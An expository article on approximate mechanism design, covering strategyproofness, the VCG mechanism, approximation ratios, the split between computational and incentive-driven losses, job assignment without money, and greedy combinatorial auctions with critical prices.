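# Approximate optimality in mechanism design, for reasons of computation and for reasons of incentives

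## Private information, honest reports and the approximation ratio

Mechanism design is a branch of economic theory about writing the rules for a joint decision when the people affected hold the facts needed to make it well. A town that wants to put a library close to its residents has to ask them where they live. A government that wants to sell a radio licence to the firm that values it most has to ask the firms how much it is worth to them. Often nobody can check the answers, and the people answering care about the result, so they may lie. Nisan remarks in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the field is rather unusual within economics in taking an engineer's view, because the theorist designs an institution instead of describing an existing one.

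Theorists call such a participant an *agent*, and what the agent alone knows is the agent's *private information*. A *mechanism* is a rule, which the designer announces in advance, that turns the agents' reports into an outcome and sometimes also into payments. Write $v_i(a)$ for what outcome $a$ is worth to agent $i$, in money. If the outcome is $a$ and the agent pays $p_i$, the agent's utility, which is the quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible, is value minus payment:

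$$u_i = v_i(a) - p_i .$$

The formula relies on two simplifying assumptions that most of the theory shares. The first is that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whatever the outcome, which is false for a bidder about to run out of money. The second is that an agent's value depends only on that agent's own information, which is false for a buyer who would pay less for a painting on hearing that a rival thinks it is a fake.

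A designer can set payments so that an agent never gains by lying, but payments are not always available. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, give the examples of political decisions, where ethical objections rule payments out, and organ donation, where the law prohibits them. A mechanism without payments consists only of an outcome rule. Such mechanisms are often easier to describe in terms of an agent's cost, such as the distance from home to the library, which the agent wants to keep small.

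### What it means for honesty to be safe

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no agent ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let $f$ be the outcome rule and let $r_{-i}$ stand for the reports of everyone except agent $i$. Then for every true valuation $v_i$, every false one $v_i'$ and every $r_{-i}$,

$$v_i(f(v_i, r_{-i})) - p_i(v_i, r_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(f(v_i', r_{-i})) - p_i(v_i', r_{-i}).$$

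The true $v_i$ appears outside the brackets on both sides because a lie changes the outcome and the payment but not how the agent values them. Without payments, the $p_i$ terms drop out. Papers on mechanisms with payments mostly use the terms "truthful" or "incentive compatible" for the same property.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, call strategyproofness a very strong requirement, because it has to hold even when other agents lie. An agent needs no assumptions about the others, since honesty is a best choice whatever they report. Economists usually require less. As Nisan explains, they assume that everybody knows the probability distribution from which the others' information comes, and require only that an agent's behaviour be best on average under that distribution.

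A randomized mechanism can be strategyproof in two senses. It is *universally strategyproof* if it chooses at random among deterministic mechanisms that are each strategyproof, so that even an agent who knows which one was chosen has no reason to lie. It is *strategyproof in expectation* if no agent can improve their expected result by lying.

A sale to a single buyer shows the difference. The buyer's value $v$ for an item lies between 0 and 1, and the seller wants the chance of a sale to equal the reported value $r$. Suppose the seller draws a random number between 0 and 1, hands over the item if the number is below $r$, and charges $r^2/2$ whether or not the buyer gets the item. The buyer's expected utility is $vr - r^2/2$, which is largest at $r = v$, so honesty is best on average. But a buyer with value 0.6 who finds out that the number is 0.1 can report 0.11 and get the item for about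 0.006 instead of 0.18. Suppose instead that the seller treats the random number as a price and sells at that price whenever $r$ is above it. The chance of a sale is still $r$ and the average payment is still $r^2/2$, but knowing the price no longer helps the buyer, because the report affects only whether the buyer gets the item, not the price.

Nisan considers the expected version the more natural requirement for most purposes, but the universal one matters when agents dislike risk or can see the results of the coin flips. Neither definition depends on money. For example, *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) calls a mechanism that places a public facility strategyproof in expectation if no agent can reduce their expected distance to the facility by lying. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) shows that mechanisms that are strategyproof only in expectation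 are strictly more powerful than universally strategyproof ones.

By the *revelation principle*, anything a designer can achieve with dominant strategies, even through an auction in rounds or a more elaborate game, can also be achieved by asking for honest reports. Suppose that every agent in some game has a dominant strategy, meaning a way of playing that is best whatever the others do. The designer can then build a new mechanism that asks each agent for the private information and makes the moves that the agent's dominant strategy prescribes. The outcome and the payments are the same as before. Lying to the new mechanism amounts to playing a different strategy in the old game, which is never an improvement, so the new mechanism is strategyproof. It follows that if no strategyproof mechanism reaches some goal, no other game with dominant strategies does either. The principle does not account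 for the effort involved, however, and Nisan notes that a mechanism with several rounds can save a great deal of communication or computation.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

The most important strategyproof mechanism with payments is easiest to understand in an auction of one item. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) gives an example with three bidders. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. The item should go to Alice, but the auctioneer does not know that. If the auctioneer gives the item free to the highest bidder, all three will bid absurdly high. If the winner pays the winning bid, Alice gains nothing by bidding her true value. She does better by bidding slightly more than $1.7 million, provided she can guess Bob's bid.

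The economist William Vickrey's solution, from 1961, is to give the item to the highest bidder and charge the second-highest bid. Alice wins, pays 1.7 million and is 0.3 million better off. Any other bid above Bob's gets her the same item at the same price, and any bid below his loses her the 0.3 million. Bob could win only by bidding over 2 million, and he would then pay 2 million for something worth 1.7 million to him. (Alice could still bribe Bob to bid low. Strategyproofness covers lies by one agent at a time, and protection against coalitions is a further property, *group strategyproofness*.)

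Alice's price has another reading. Without her, Bob would have had the item, and the others' total value would have been 1.7 million. With her there, it is zero. She pays exactly the loss that her presence causes them. Bob and Carol cause no loss and pay nothing. The *VCG mechanism*, after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, applies that reading to any set of outcomes. Let $r_j$ be the valuation that agent $j$ reports. The mechanism picks an outcome $a$ that makes the total $\sum_j r_j(a)$ as large as possible, and charges agent $i$

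$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(a),$$

which is the best total the others could have had without agent $i$, minus the total they do have.

The proof that this is strategyproof takes a few lines. Subtract the payment from the agent's true value:

$$u_i = \Big[\, v_i(a) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(a) \Big] \;-\; \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(b).$$

The last term does not depend on agent $i$'s report. The bracket is the total value of outcome $a$, counting agent $i$'s true valuation and the others' reported ones. Agent $i$'s report affects the bracket only through the choice of $a$. If agent $i$ reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the $a$ that maximizes the bracket, so no lie can make it larger.

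That last step requires the exact maximum. If the rule returned an outcome that was only close to the best one, a bidder might be able to lie in a way that led to a better outcome, and would keep the improvement. Lehmann and colleagues warn that honest bidding is no longer guaranteed once the allocation is less than optimal. They also point out that the payments add computation, since the first term of $p_i$ requires a separate maximization for each bidder.

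### Objectives, and how to measure falling short of them

VCG maximizes the *total value* of the outcome to the agents. This excludes the agents' payments, which count as transfers, so it is not the seller's revenue. Designers often want something else. The *social cost* is the sum of the agents' costs, and the *maximum cost* is the cost of the worst-off agent. An outcome with a lower social cost can have a higher maximum cost. If three residents live at points 0, 2 and 10 on a street, a library at point 2 gives a social cost of 10 and a maximum cost of 8, while one at point 5 gives 13 and 5.

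When the outcome is random, Procaccia and Tennenholtz take the expected value of each objective. For the maximum cost, this means finding the maximum in each outcome before averaging. If residents live at 0 and 1 and a coin toss chooses between those two sites, each resident's expected distance is one half, but someone always walks the full distance, so the expected maximum cost is 1.

In scheduling problems, the agents own machines, the outcome is an assignment of jobs to machines, and an agent's cost is the time that agent's machine spends working. The maximum cost is called the *makespan*, which is the time at which the last machine finishes its jobs. The VCG proof doesn't apply to the makespan because the bracketed expression that the agent wants to maximize is a sum, while the makespan is a maximum.

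The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is the worst case, over all inputs, of the mechanism's cost divided by the lowest possible cost:

$$\text{ratio} = \max_{x} \frac{\text{cost of the mechanism's outcome on } x}{\text{lowest possible cost on } x}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the mechanism is always optimal, and a ratio of 2 means that its result can be up to twice as bad as the optimum. When the goal is to maximize a value, the ratio is the optimal value divided by the mechanism's value, so 1 still means optimal. Some authors use percentages instead. For example, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) discusses a guarantee of 63% of the best value, which is a ratio of about 1.6.

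In this example, all reports are honest for now. Jobs arrive in a list, and each goes to whichever of two identical machines has less work so far. If the jobs take 1, 1 and 2 hours, the first two go to different machines and the third has to join one of them, so the makespan is 3 hours. Putting the two short jobs together would have given a makespan of 2 hours, so the rule's makespan on this input is 1.5 times the optimum.

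The rule does no worse on any other list. Let $T$ be the total length of all jobs and $p$ the length of the job that finishes last. That job went to the machine with less work, so it started no later than $(T-p)/2$ and finished no later than $T/2 + p/2$. No schedule can finish before $T/2$, or before $p$. The rule therefore never exceeds 1.5 times the optimum, and the ratio is exactly 1.5. Like many proofs about approximation, this one uses a lower bound on the optimum without finding the optimum itself.

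### Computable in practice

Anyone can find the best schedule for three jobs by hand. Larger problems need an algorithm, and the standard test of whether an algorithm is usable is whether it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps on $n$ bids needs a million steps for a hundred bids, which a computer can do quickly.

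Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen use an auction of many items, in which each bidder wants one particular bundle and nothing less, to show how exact maximization becomes impractical. The auctioneer must find the most valuable set of bidders whose bundles do not overlap, and $n$ bidders form $2^n$ sets. At a billion sets a second, trying them all takes about 13 days for 50 bidders and some 40 trillion years for 100.

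Some problems with that many candidates have a shortcut. Nobody knows of one for this problem, and there is reason to doubt that one exists because the problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and says that tens of thousands of such problems either all have fast algorithms or all lack them. This question, known as P versus NP, remains open as of December 2026. Fortnow firmly believes that no fast algorithm exists, and does not expect to live to see a proof.

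NP-hardness is strong evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not prove that the problem takes exponential time. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, does take exponential time. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$.

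There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer's memory. Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that it brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Results that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected.

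The auction with Alice, Bob and Carol achieves a ratio of 1 because the highest of three bids is trivial to find and the second-price rule ensures that no bidder can gain by lying. In other problems, designers settle for ratios of 1.5, 2 or much worse, sometimes because the optimum is too hard to compute and sometimes because the agents would lie. What forces a designer to accept a ratio above 1?

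## Two reasons for accepting less than the optimum, and how to tell them apart

Suppose the designer has a computer that finishes any calculation instantly, while the agents can still lie about their private information. In some problems the ratio then falls to 1. For example, an auctioneer with many items could try every combination of bidders, run the VCG mechanism exactly, and get the best allocation from honest bids. The loss in such a problem is a *computational approximation*, because only the shortage of computing time causes it.

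In other problems, the optimum is easy to compute but gives people a reason to lie. To keep the longest walk to a library as short as possible, a town should build halfway between its two outermost residents, which takes one addition and one division to work out. But if the residents live at 0, 2 and 10, the one at 10 can claim to live at 20 and move the library from 5 to 10. If the town chooses a worse site so that no one can gain by lying this way, that site is an *incentive-driven approximation*.

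A problem can also involve both. Let $R$ be the lowest ratio that strategyproof mechanisms can achieve with no limit on running time, and $R_{\text{poly}}$ the lowest that they can achieve in polynomial time. Since a time limit only removes mechanisms from the list of candidates,

$$1 \le R \le R_{\text{poly}} .$$

Incentives account for the step from 1 to $R$. The limit on computing accounts for the step from $R$ to $R_{\text{poly}}$.

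### Three classes of problem

The usual classification began with *A lower bound for scheduling mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali, first presented in 2007), which distinguishes two major classes of problems. In one, an optimal strategyproof mechanism exists, but finding the optimum is NP-hard. This class includes the auction of many items, and scheduling when a machine's speed is its only private information. For that scheduling problem, Archer and Tardos found a strategyproof version of the optimal algorithm, but it takes exponential time.

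In the other class, no strategyproof mechanism is optimal, even with payments, whether or not the optimum is hard to compute. The standard example is scheduling on *unrelated machines*, where each machine has its own private running time for every job.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz, whose paper first appeared in 2009, credit Christodoulou and colleagues with both classes and add a new one. In the new class, the optimum is easy to compute and payments would make it strategyproof, but the designer cannot use payments. As with unrelated machines, unlimited computing would not help, but here permission to charge the agents would solve the problem completely. Whether a problem belongs to this class can therefore depend on law or ethics as well as mathematics.

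The loss from giving up payments can be severe. Suppose a single item is auctioned and the auctioneer cannot charge anyone. If a bidder's chance of getting the item depended on the reported value, the bidder would report whatever value gave the best chance, so in a strategyproof mechanism the chance cannot depend on the bidder's own report. When $n$ bidders all report a value of 1, at least one of them gets the item with probability at most $1/n$. If that bidder's value rises to a million, the probability stays the same, and the expected value of the outcome is only about $1/n$ of the optimum. The ratio of the optimum to the expected value can therefore get as close to $n$ as one likes. Dughmi and Ghosh (2010) observe in *Truthful Assignment without Money* that no mechanism can do better than giving the item away at random.

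Procaccia and Tennenholtz therefore limit their proposal to problems that have reasonable strategyproof mechanisms without payments. In particular, they have to avoid problems covered by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem applies when a deterministic rule chooses among three or more outcomes, any of which can win, and agents may rank the outcomes in any order. The only strategyproof rules are then dictatorships, which always follow the same agent's preferences. The theorem doesn't apply to placing a library on a street, because residents are known to want the library close to them, which rules out some rankings of the locations.

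### Approximation as a way to obtain honesty

According to Procaccia and Tennenholtz, approximation in earlier work on mechanisms was usually "a necessary evil" that designers accepted to get around computational complexity. *A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Fadaei, 2016) gives a simple example of how it undermines VCG-style payments. An auctioneer approximates the best outcome by giving the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. If Alice, Bob and Carol honestly bid $2 million, $1.7 million and $1 million, Bob gets the item for $1 million, and the outcome is worth 85% of the optimum. But Alice can lower her bid to $1.5 million, which makes it the second-highest, and get the item for $1 million. Designers who approximated for reasons of computation therefore had to invent new payments so that bidders wouldn't gain by lying.

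Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose using approximation to make honesty possible. When the exact optimum rewards lying, the designer chooses a different outcome, one that nobody can improve for themselves by lying, and uses the approximation ratio to measure how far that outcome falls short of the optimum. As Fadaei puts it, this technique is not meant to deal with intractability at all.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz wrote two introductions to "Approximate Mechanism Design without Money" because they expected computer scientists and economists to find different parts of the idea new. Computer scientists were used to approximation, so for them the new part was doing without money. They had almost always assumed that the mechanism could make payments, and Nisan and Ronen, who founded the field of algorithmic mechanism design, even included payments in their definition of a mechanism. Procaccia and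 Tennenholtz object that payments over the internet are notoriously hard to implement because of security and banking problems.

Economists had long studied mechanisms without money, for example in matching and kidney exchange, but approximation was new to them in this setting. They typically judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as *Pareto efficiency*, which means that no other outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Many outcomes can have such a property. With residents at 0, 2 and 10, every library site between 0 and 10 is Pareto efficient, since moving the library from any of them takes it further from somebody. Choosing among these sites requires a numerical objective, and so does calculating an approximation ratio.

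Procaccia and Tennenholtz claim only limited novelty, acknowledging that others had already built strategyproof approximation mechanisms without payments. In 2007, for example, LeGrand and colleagues studied a voting problem in which voters could manipulate the optimal solution, and noted that choosing the best outcome for a randomly selected voter is strategyproof. But that optimum was also hard to compute, so a designer would have needed an approximation even if every voter had been honest. Procaccia and Tennenholtz chose problems whose optima are easy to compute, so only incentives could be a reason to accept less than the optimum.

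### What the lower bounds rest on

A *lower bound* on the ratio is a proof that no mechanism of a certain kind can achieve a better ratio. These proofs look very different for the two kinds of approximation.

A computational lower bound has to exclude every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Fortnow explains in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers lack the tools to prove strong bounds of this kind unconditionally, so they start from an assumption such as P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos showed that no polynomial-time algorithm for scheduling on unrelated machines has a ratio below 1.5, even when the machines report honestly. It is NP-hard to tell whether a set of jobs, each taking a whole number of hours on each machine, can finish within 2 hours. If it can't, every schedule takes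 at least 3. An algorithm with a ratio below 1.5 would always find a schedule shorter than 3 hours when a 2-hour schedule exists, so it would solve the NP-hard problem.

Some computational bounds need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. In 2016 Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in two of these, the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, though he doubted that anyone would disprove them in the near future. The first has since been disproved. OpenAI proved the second, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. The Unique Games Conjecture says that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard, so bounds that depended on it now need only P ≠ NP. One such bound concerns *vertex cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm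 can guarantee a ratio below 2 by any fixed amount.

The strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted along with the ordinary one. Bounds that rest on either have lost their support, although, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, they may still be true. Bounds that rest on P ≠ NP or come from incentives are unaffected.

P versus NP remains open despite a run of notable results. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Researchers had regarded this algebraic counterpart as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he believes solving P versus NP requires new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

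Incentive lower bounds don't depend on any of this. An ordinary algorithm can treat each input separately, but a strategyproof mechanism's outcome for one set of reports limits what it may do when a single agent changes a report. Christodoulou and colleagues call the algorithms behind such mechanisms "holistic" because the designer must consider all inputs together. To prove a lower bound, it is often enough to pick two or three *profiles*, each consisting of one report from every agent, and show that no permitted combination of outcomes is good on all of them. The argument about the free item compared only two profiles, and it applies to mechanisms with any running time, even to rules that no computer could carry out.

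These bounds have their own assumptions about what agents can misreport, whether payments are possible and which definition of strategyproofness applies. Changing these assumptions can change the bound or eliminate it.

### The test applied: assigning jobs without payments

Dughmi and Ghosh studied a family of problems in which both kinds of loss occur. A designer assigns jobs to machines without using money, and the agents are the jobs' owners. Everyone knows what a job would be worth on each machine that can run it, but only the job's owner knows which machines those are. An owner can therefore lie about whether a machine is compatible, though a job gains nothing from being assigned to a machine that cannot run it. The same model describes people dividing up tasks when their skills are public but their free hours are private.

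Dughmi and Ghosh assume that values are public because, if they were private, the problem would include the free-item problem, which has a ratio of $n$. This is a substantial restriction, but it suits cases where the value later becomes public, for instance through a verifiable financial transaction.

In *weighted matching*, each machine takes one job, and a job may be worth more on one machine than on another. Standard algorithms find the assignment with the highest total value in polynomial time. But suppose that job 1 is worth 1.1 on machine A and 1 on machine B, while job 2 is worth 1 on machine A and cannot use B. The best assignment puts job 1 on B and job 2 on A, for a total of 2. If the owner of job 1 hides that it can use B, the best assignment for the reported values puts job 1 on A and leaves job 2 out. The owner gains 0.1, and the total drops to 1.1.

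No deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2 here, and the proof needs only two profiles. Let machine A be worth $\gamma$ to either job and machine B be worth 1, where $\gamma$ is slightly more than 1.

In the first profile, both owners report that both machines are compatible. The optimum is $\gamma + 1$. A mechanism that leaves one job unassigned gets at most $\gamma$, so its ratio is already close to 2. Any better mechanism gives A to one job and B to the other. Say job 2 gets B.

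In the second profile, the owner of job 2 reports only machine A. The optimum is still $\gamma + 1$, with job 2 on A and job 1 on B. But the mechanism cannot put job 2 on A. If it did, the owner of job 2 could hide machine B in the first profile and get $\gamma$ instead of 1. Job 2 therefore gets nothing of value, the total is at most $\gamma$, and the ratio is at least

$$\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma},$$

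which approaches 2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Nothing in the argument refers to running time.

The bound is much weaker for randomized mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation. In the first profile, one of the jobs gets A with probability at most one half, so its expected value is at most $(\gamma+1)/2$. If this is job 2, it must not gain by hiding machine B, so its probability $p$ of getting A in the second profile must satisfy $p\gamma \le (\gamma+1)/2$. The expected total in that profile is at most $\gamma + p$. The bound is strongest at $\gamma = 1+\sqrt{2}$, where it is about 1.09. Dughmi and Ghosh thus leave a wide gap for randomized mechanisms between this bound and the ratio of 2 that they achieve without randomness.

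Their mechanism is greedy. It lists all job-machine pairs in descending order of their public values and goes down the list, accepting a pair whenever the owner reports it as compatible and both the job and the machine are still free. An honest owner gets the first available compatible pair on the list. Hiding that pair can only lead to a later one, which is worth no more, and reporting an incompatible pair as compatible can only win a useless machine. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof.

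The mechanism's ratio is at most 2 because, whenever it misses a pair from the optimal assignment, it has already accepted a pair worth at least as much that uses the same job or machine, and each accepted pair can block at most two optimal ones. In the example with values of 1.1 and 1, the mechanism puts job 1 on machine A immediately. Its owner would have lied to get this assignment but now gets it by reporting honestly, and so has no reason to lie.

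The incentive problem disappears if a job is worth the same on every machine that can run it. Dughmi and Ghosh prove that a mechanism can then choose an optimal assignment and remain strategyproof, provided that it breaks ties in a fixed order that does not depend on the reports. Suppose that an honest owner's job is left out, but that a lie would get it onto a compatible machine. Both assignments are possible under either report, because one leaves the job out and the other puts it on a machine that the owner lists both times. Each is optimal under one of the reports, so they have the same total value. The fixed order would therefore pick the same one both times, so the lie could not have changed the outcome.

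This proof works for *unweighted matching*, where every pair has the same value and the optimum is easy to find. It also works for the *multiple knapsack problem*, where jobs have different sizes and values and each machine can hold several jobs up to its capacity. With these compatibility restrictions, the knapsack problem is *APX-hard*, so the optimum is hard to find, and there is a fixed ratio above 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. Only computation causes a loss in this case.

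The table applies the test to the whole family. The last column gives the ratios that Dughmi and Ghosh achieved in polynomial time in 2010. The ratios for the four hard problems come from randomized mechanisms and are not lower bounds.

| Problem | Is the optimum computable in polynomial time? | Is the optimum strategyproof with unlimited computing? | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matching | Yes | Yes | 1 |
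| Weighted matching | Yes | No | 2 |
| Multiple knapsack | No, unless P = NP | Yes | 2 |
| Value fixed for each job, size varies by machine | No, unless P = NP | Yes | 4 |
| Size fixed for each job, value varies by machine | No, unless P = NP | No | 4 |
| Both value and size vary by machine | No, unless P = NP | No | Grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs |

Weighted matching and multiple knapsack both have a 2 in the last column, for different reasons. With unlimited computing, a designer could bring the ratio for multiple knapsack down to 1, but no deterministic mechanism for weighted matching can improve on 2 even then.

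Where size is fixed but value varies, the ratio of 4 is the product of two losses. Dughmi and Ghosh first let the mechanism split jobs into fractions across several machines, which makes the optimum easy to compute. This fractional optimum is not strategyproof, and they lose a factor of 2 in making it so. They lose another factor of 2 when they use a lottery to turn the fractions into an assignment of whole jobs. For multiple knapsack, the fractional optimum is already strategyproof if ties are broken consistently, so only the loss from the lottery remains.

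## When the best outcome is too hard to compute

In a *combinatorial auction*, a seller offers several goods at once and people bid for bundles of them. Sellers use this format when the value of a good depends on what comes with it, as a left shoe is nearly worthless without the right one. If the seller auctioned the two shoes separately, they might go to different people, and a bidder might bid less for the first for fear of losing the second.

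With unlimited computing, the VCG mechanism would get the best allocation from honest bids here too. But each bidder would have to report a value for every bundle, and $k$ goods form $2^k$ bundles, about a million for 20 goods. Lehmann and colleagues avoid this by assuming that bidders are *single-minded*, meaning that each wants one particular bundle and nothing less. A bid is then one bundle and one amount of money. They mention an auction of timber rights in New Zealand whose bidders were nearly single-minded, because they typically wanted all the locations in one area.

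### Choosing the winners

Single-minded bids are short, but finding the best set of winners is still NP-hard. Lehmann and colleagues prove this with *independent set*, the problem of picking as many points as possible in a network without picking two that share a link. They turn the network into an auction by making every link a good and every point a bidder who offers 1 for all the links that touch it. For example, four points in a row, joined by links $a$, $b$ and $c$, become four bidders who want $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c\}$. Two bidders conflict exactly when their points share a link, so the best allocation is a largest independent set. In the example, two bidders can win, such as those who want $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. A fast method for choosing the winners would therefore solve independent set, which is NP-hard.

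Even a good approximation can be too hard to compute. Håstad proved, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm for independent set on $N$ points can guarantee a ratio of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Zuckerman later derived the same bound from P ≠ NP alone, as Lovett (2026) recounts in *Approximating Independent Sets Using Additive Combinatorics*. A network of $N$ points has at most about $N^2/2$ links, so for an auction of $k$ goods the bound becomes roughly $k^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. Picking a single point gives a ratio of $N$, and according to Lovett, the best known polynomial-time algorithm improves on that by less than a factor of $(\log N)^3$. Lovett's own algorithm does better but takes more than polynomial time.

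The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not make the winners easy to find either. They still take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps on logical formulas with $n$ variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that no algorithm can solve this problem in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and they show that independent set would then have the same limit.

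### A greedy auction

Lehmann and colleagues propose an auction that does run in polynomial time. It ranks the bids by

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{|S|}},$$

where $b$ is the amount of the bid and $|S|$ is the number of goods in the bundle. It then goes down the list and accepts every bid whose goods are all still available.

The square root is a compromise between two simpler rankings. Suppose there are 100 goods. If the auction ranked bids by amount alone, one bidder offering 1.01 for all the goods would shut out 100 bidders offering 1 for a good each, and the auction would achieve about 1% of the best value. If it ranked them by the average amount per good, a bid of 1.01 for one good would beat a bid of 100 for all of them, with a similar loss. With the square root, the better bids win in both cases. The auction can still pick the worse bid, since 1.01 for one good beats 10 for all 100, but the best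 value is then about 10 times what the auction achieves, instead of about 100 times.

Ten is the square root of 100, and Lehmann and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt{k}$. To see why, take any bid $i$ in the best allocation. Either the greedy auction accepts it, or some accepted bid $j$ blocks it by sharing a good with it and ranking at least as high. (Count an accepted bid as blocking itself.) In both cases

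$$b_i \le \frac{b_j}{\sqrt{|S_j|}}\,\sqrt{|S_i|}.$$

We now add this up over the optimal bids that $j$ blocks. There are at most $|S_j|$ of them, because their bundles do not overlap and each contains a good from $S_j$. Together they contain at most $k$ goods. Within those limits, the sum of the terms $\sqrt{|S_i|}$ is largest when the bundles are equal in size, so it is at most $\sqrt{|S_j|}\sqrt{k}$. The optimal bids that $j$ blocks are therefore worth at most $b_j\sqrt{k}$ in total, and adding up over all accepted bids gives the result.

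The loss arises because one accepted bid can block many others. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) studies the same ranking in auctions where winners pay their own bids, and it gives the same explanation for the square root.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{k}$ by any fixed power of $k$, even if all the bidders are honest. In that sense the greedy auction is as good as possible, but its guarantee is weak. With 100 goods, it guarantees only a tenth of the best value. In an auction built from a dense network, $\sqrt{k}$ is about $0.7N$, hardly better than the ratio of $N$ from selling to a single bidder.

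### Monotone rules and critical prices

We have assumed so far that bidders are honest, but whether they are depends on the prices. Suppose that Dana bids 10 for $\{a\}$, Emil bids 14 for $\{a,b\}$ and Fay bids 3 for $\{b\}$. Emil's bid has a score of $14/\sqrt{2}$, or about 9.9, so it ranks just below Dana's, which has a score of 10. The greedy auction accepts Dana's bid, rejects Emil's and accepts Fay's, for a total of 13. The best possible total is 14, from accepting Emil's bid alone.

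The obvious pricing rule, which puts the greedy allocation into the VCG formula, can charge a winner more than her good is worth to her. Without Dana, the auction would have accepted Emil, and the others' total value would have been 14. With Dana, their total is 3, all of it Fay's. Dana therefore pays $14 - 3 = 11$ for a good worth 10 to her. She would have been better off bidding 9, because she would have lost and paid nothing.

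| Bidder | Bundle | Bid | Rank | Result | VCG formula | Critical price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $\{a\}$ | 10 | 10 | Wins | 11 | 9.9 |
| Emil | $\{a,b\}$ | 14 | 9.9 | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| Fay | $\{b\}$ | 3 | 3 | Wins | 0 | 0 |

Under VCG payments, an honest bidder's utility is the total value with that bidder minus the total value without them. With exact maximization, this difference cannot be negative, because the mechanism could always ignore the bidder. But the greedy auction reaches a total of 13 with Dana and 14 without her, so she loses 1.

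Lehmann and colleagues instead charge each winner the *critical price*, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. Dana wins as long as she ranks above Emil, so she pays $14/\sqrt{2}$, about 9.9, and gains about 0.1. Fay pays nothing, because Dana has already blocked Emil and Fay would have won with any bid. In general, a winner with bundle $S$ pays $\sqrt{|S|}$ times the rank of the highest-ranked rejected bid that the auction would have accepted without this winner. If there is no such bid, the price is zero. With a single good, the method reduces to the second-price auction.

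A critical price exists only if the allocation rule is *monotone*, meaning that a winner still wins after raising the bid or dropping goods from the bundle. The greedy rule is monotone because both changes move the bid up the list and neither creates a new conflict. No single-minded bidder can gain by lying if the rule is monotone, losers pay nothing, and each winner gets exactly the requested bundle at the critical price. The price doesn't depend on the amount the bidder offers, so an honest bid wins whenever the bundle is worth more than the price and loses whenever it is worth less. Lying about the bundle doesn't help either. Leaving out a needed good makes the rest worthless to the bidder, and asking for extra goods never lowers the price, because any amount that wins the larger bundle would also win the smaller one.

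The critical price is also the only price here that gives bidders no reason to misreport their values. If the auction charged less, a losing bidder whose value lay between the two prices would overbid to win. If it charged more, a winner whose value lay between them would underbid to lose.

When each agent's private information is one number, monotone rules with critical payments are the only strategyproof ones, a characterization that Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen credit to Roger Myerson. The designer then needs only a good algorithm that is also monotone. Sometimes requiring monotonicity doesn't weaken the approximation guarantee, as in the knapsack problem, where bidders of known sizes compete for a shared capacity. A classic algorithm by Ibarra and Kim gets 99% of the best value, or any other fixed percentage below 100, in polynomial time. It isn't monotone, but Briest and colleagues modified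 it to be monotone with the same guarantee.

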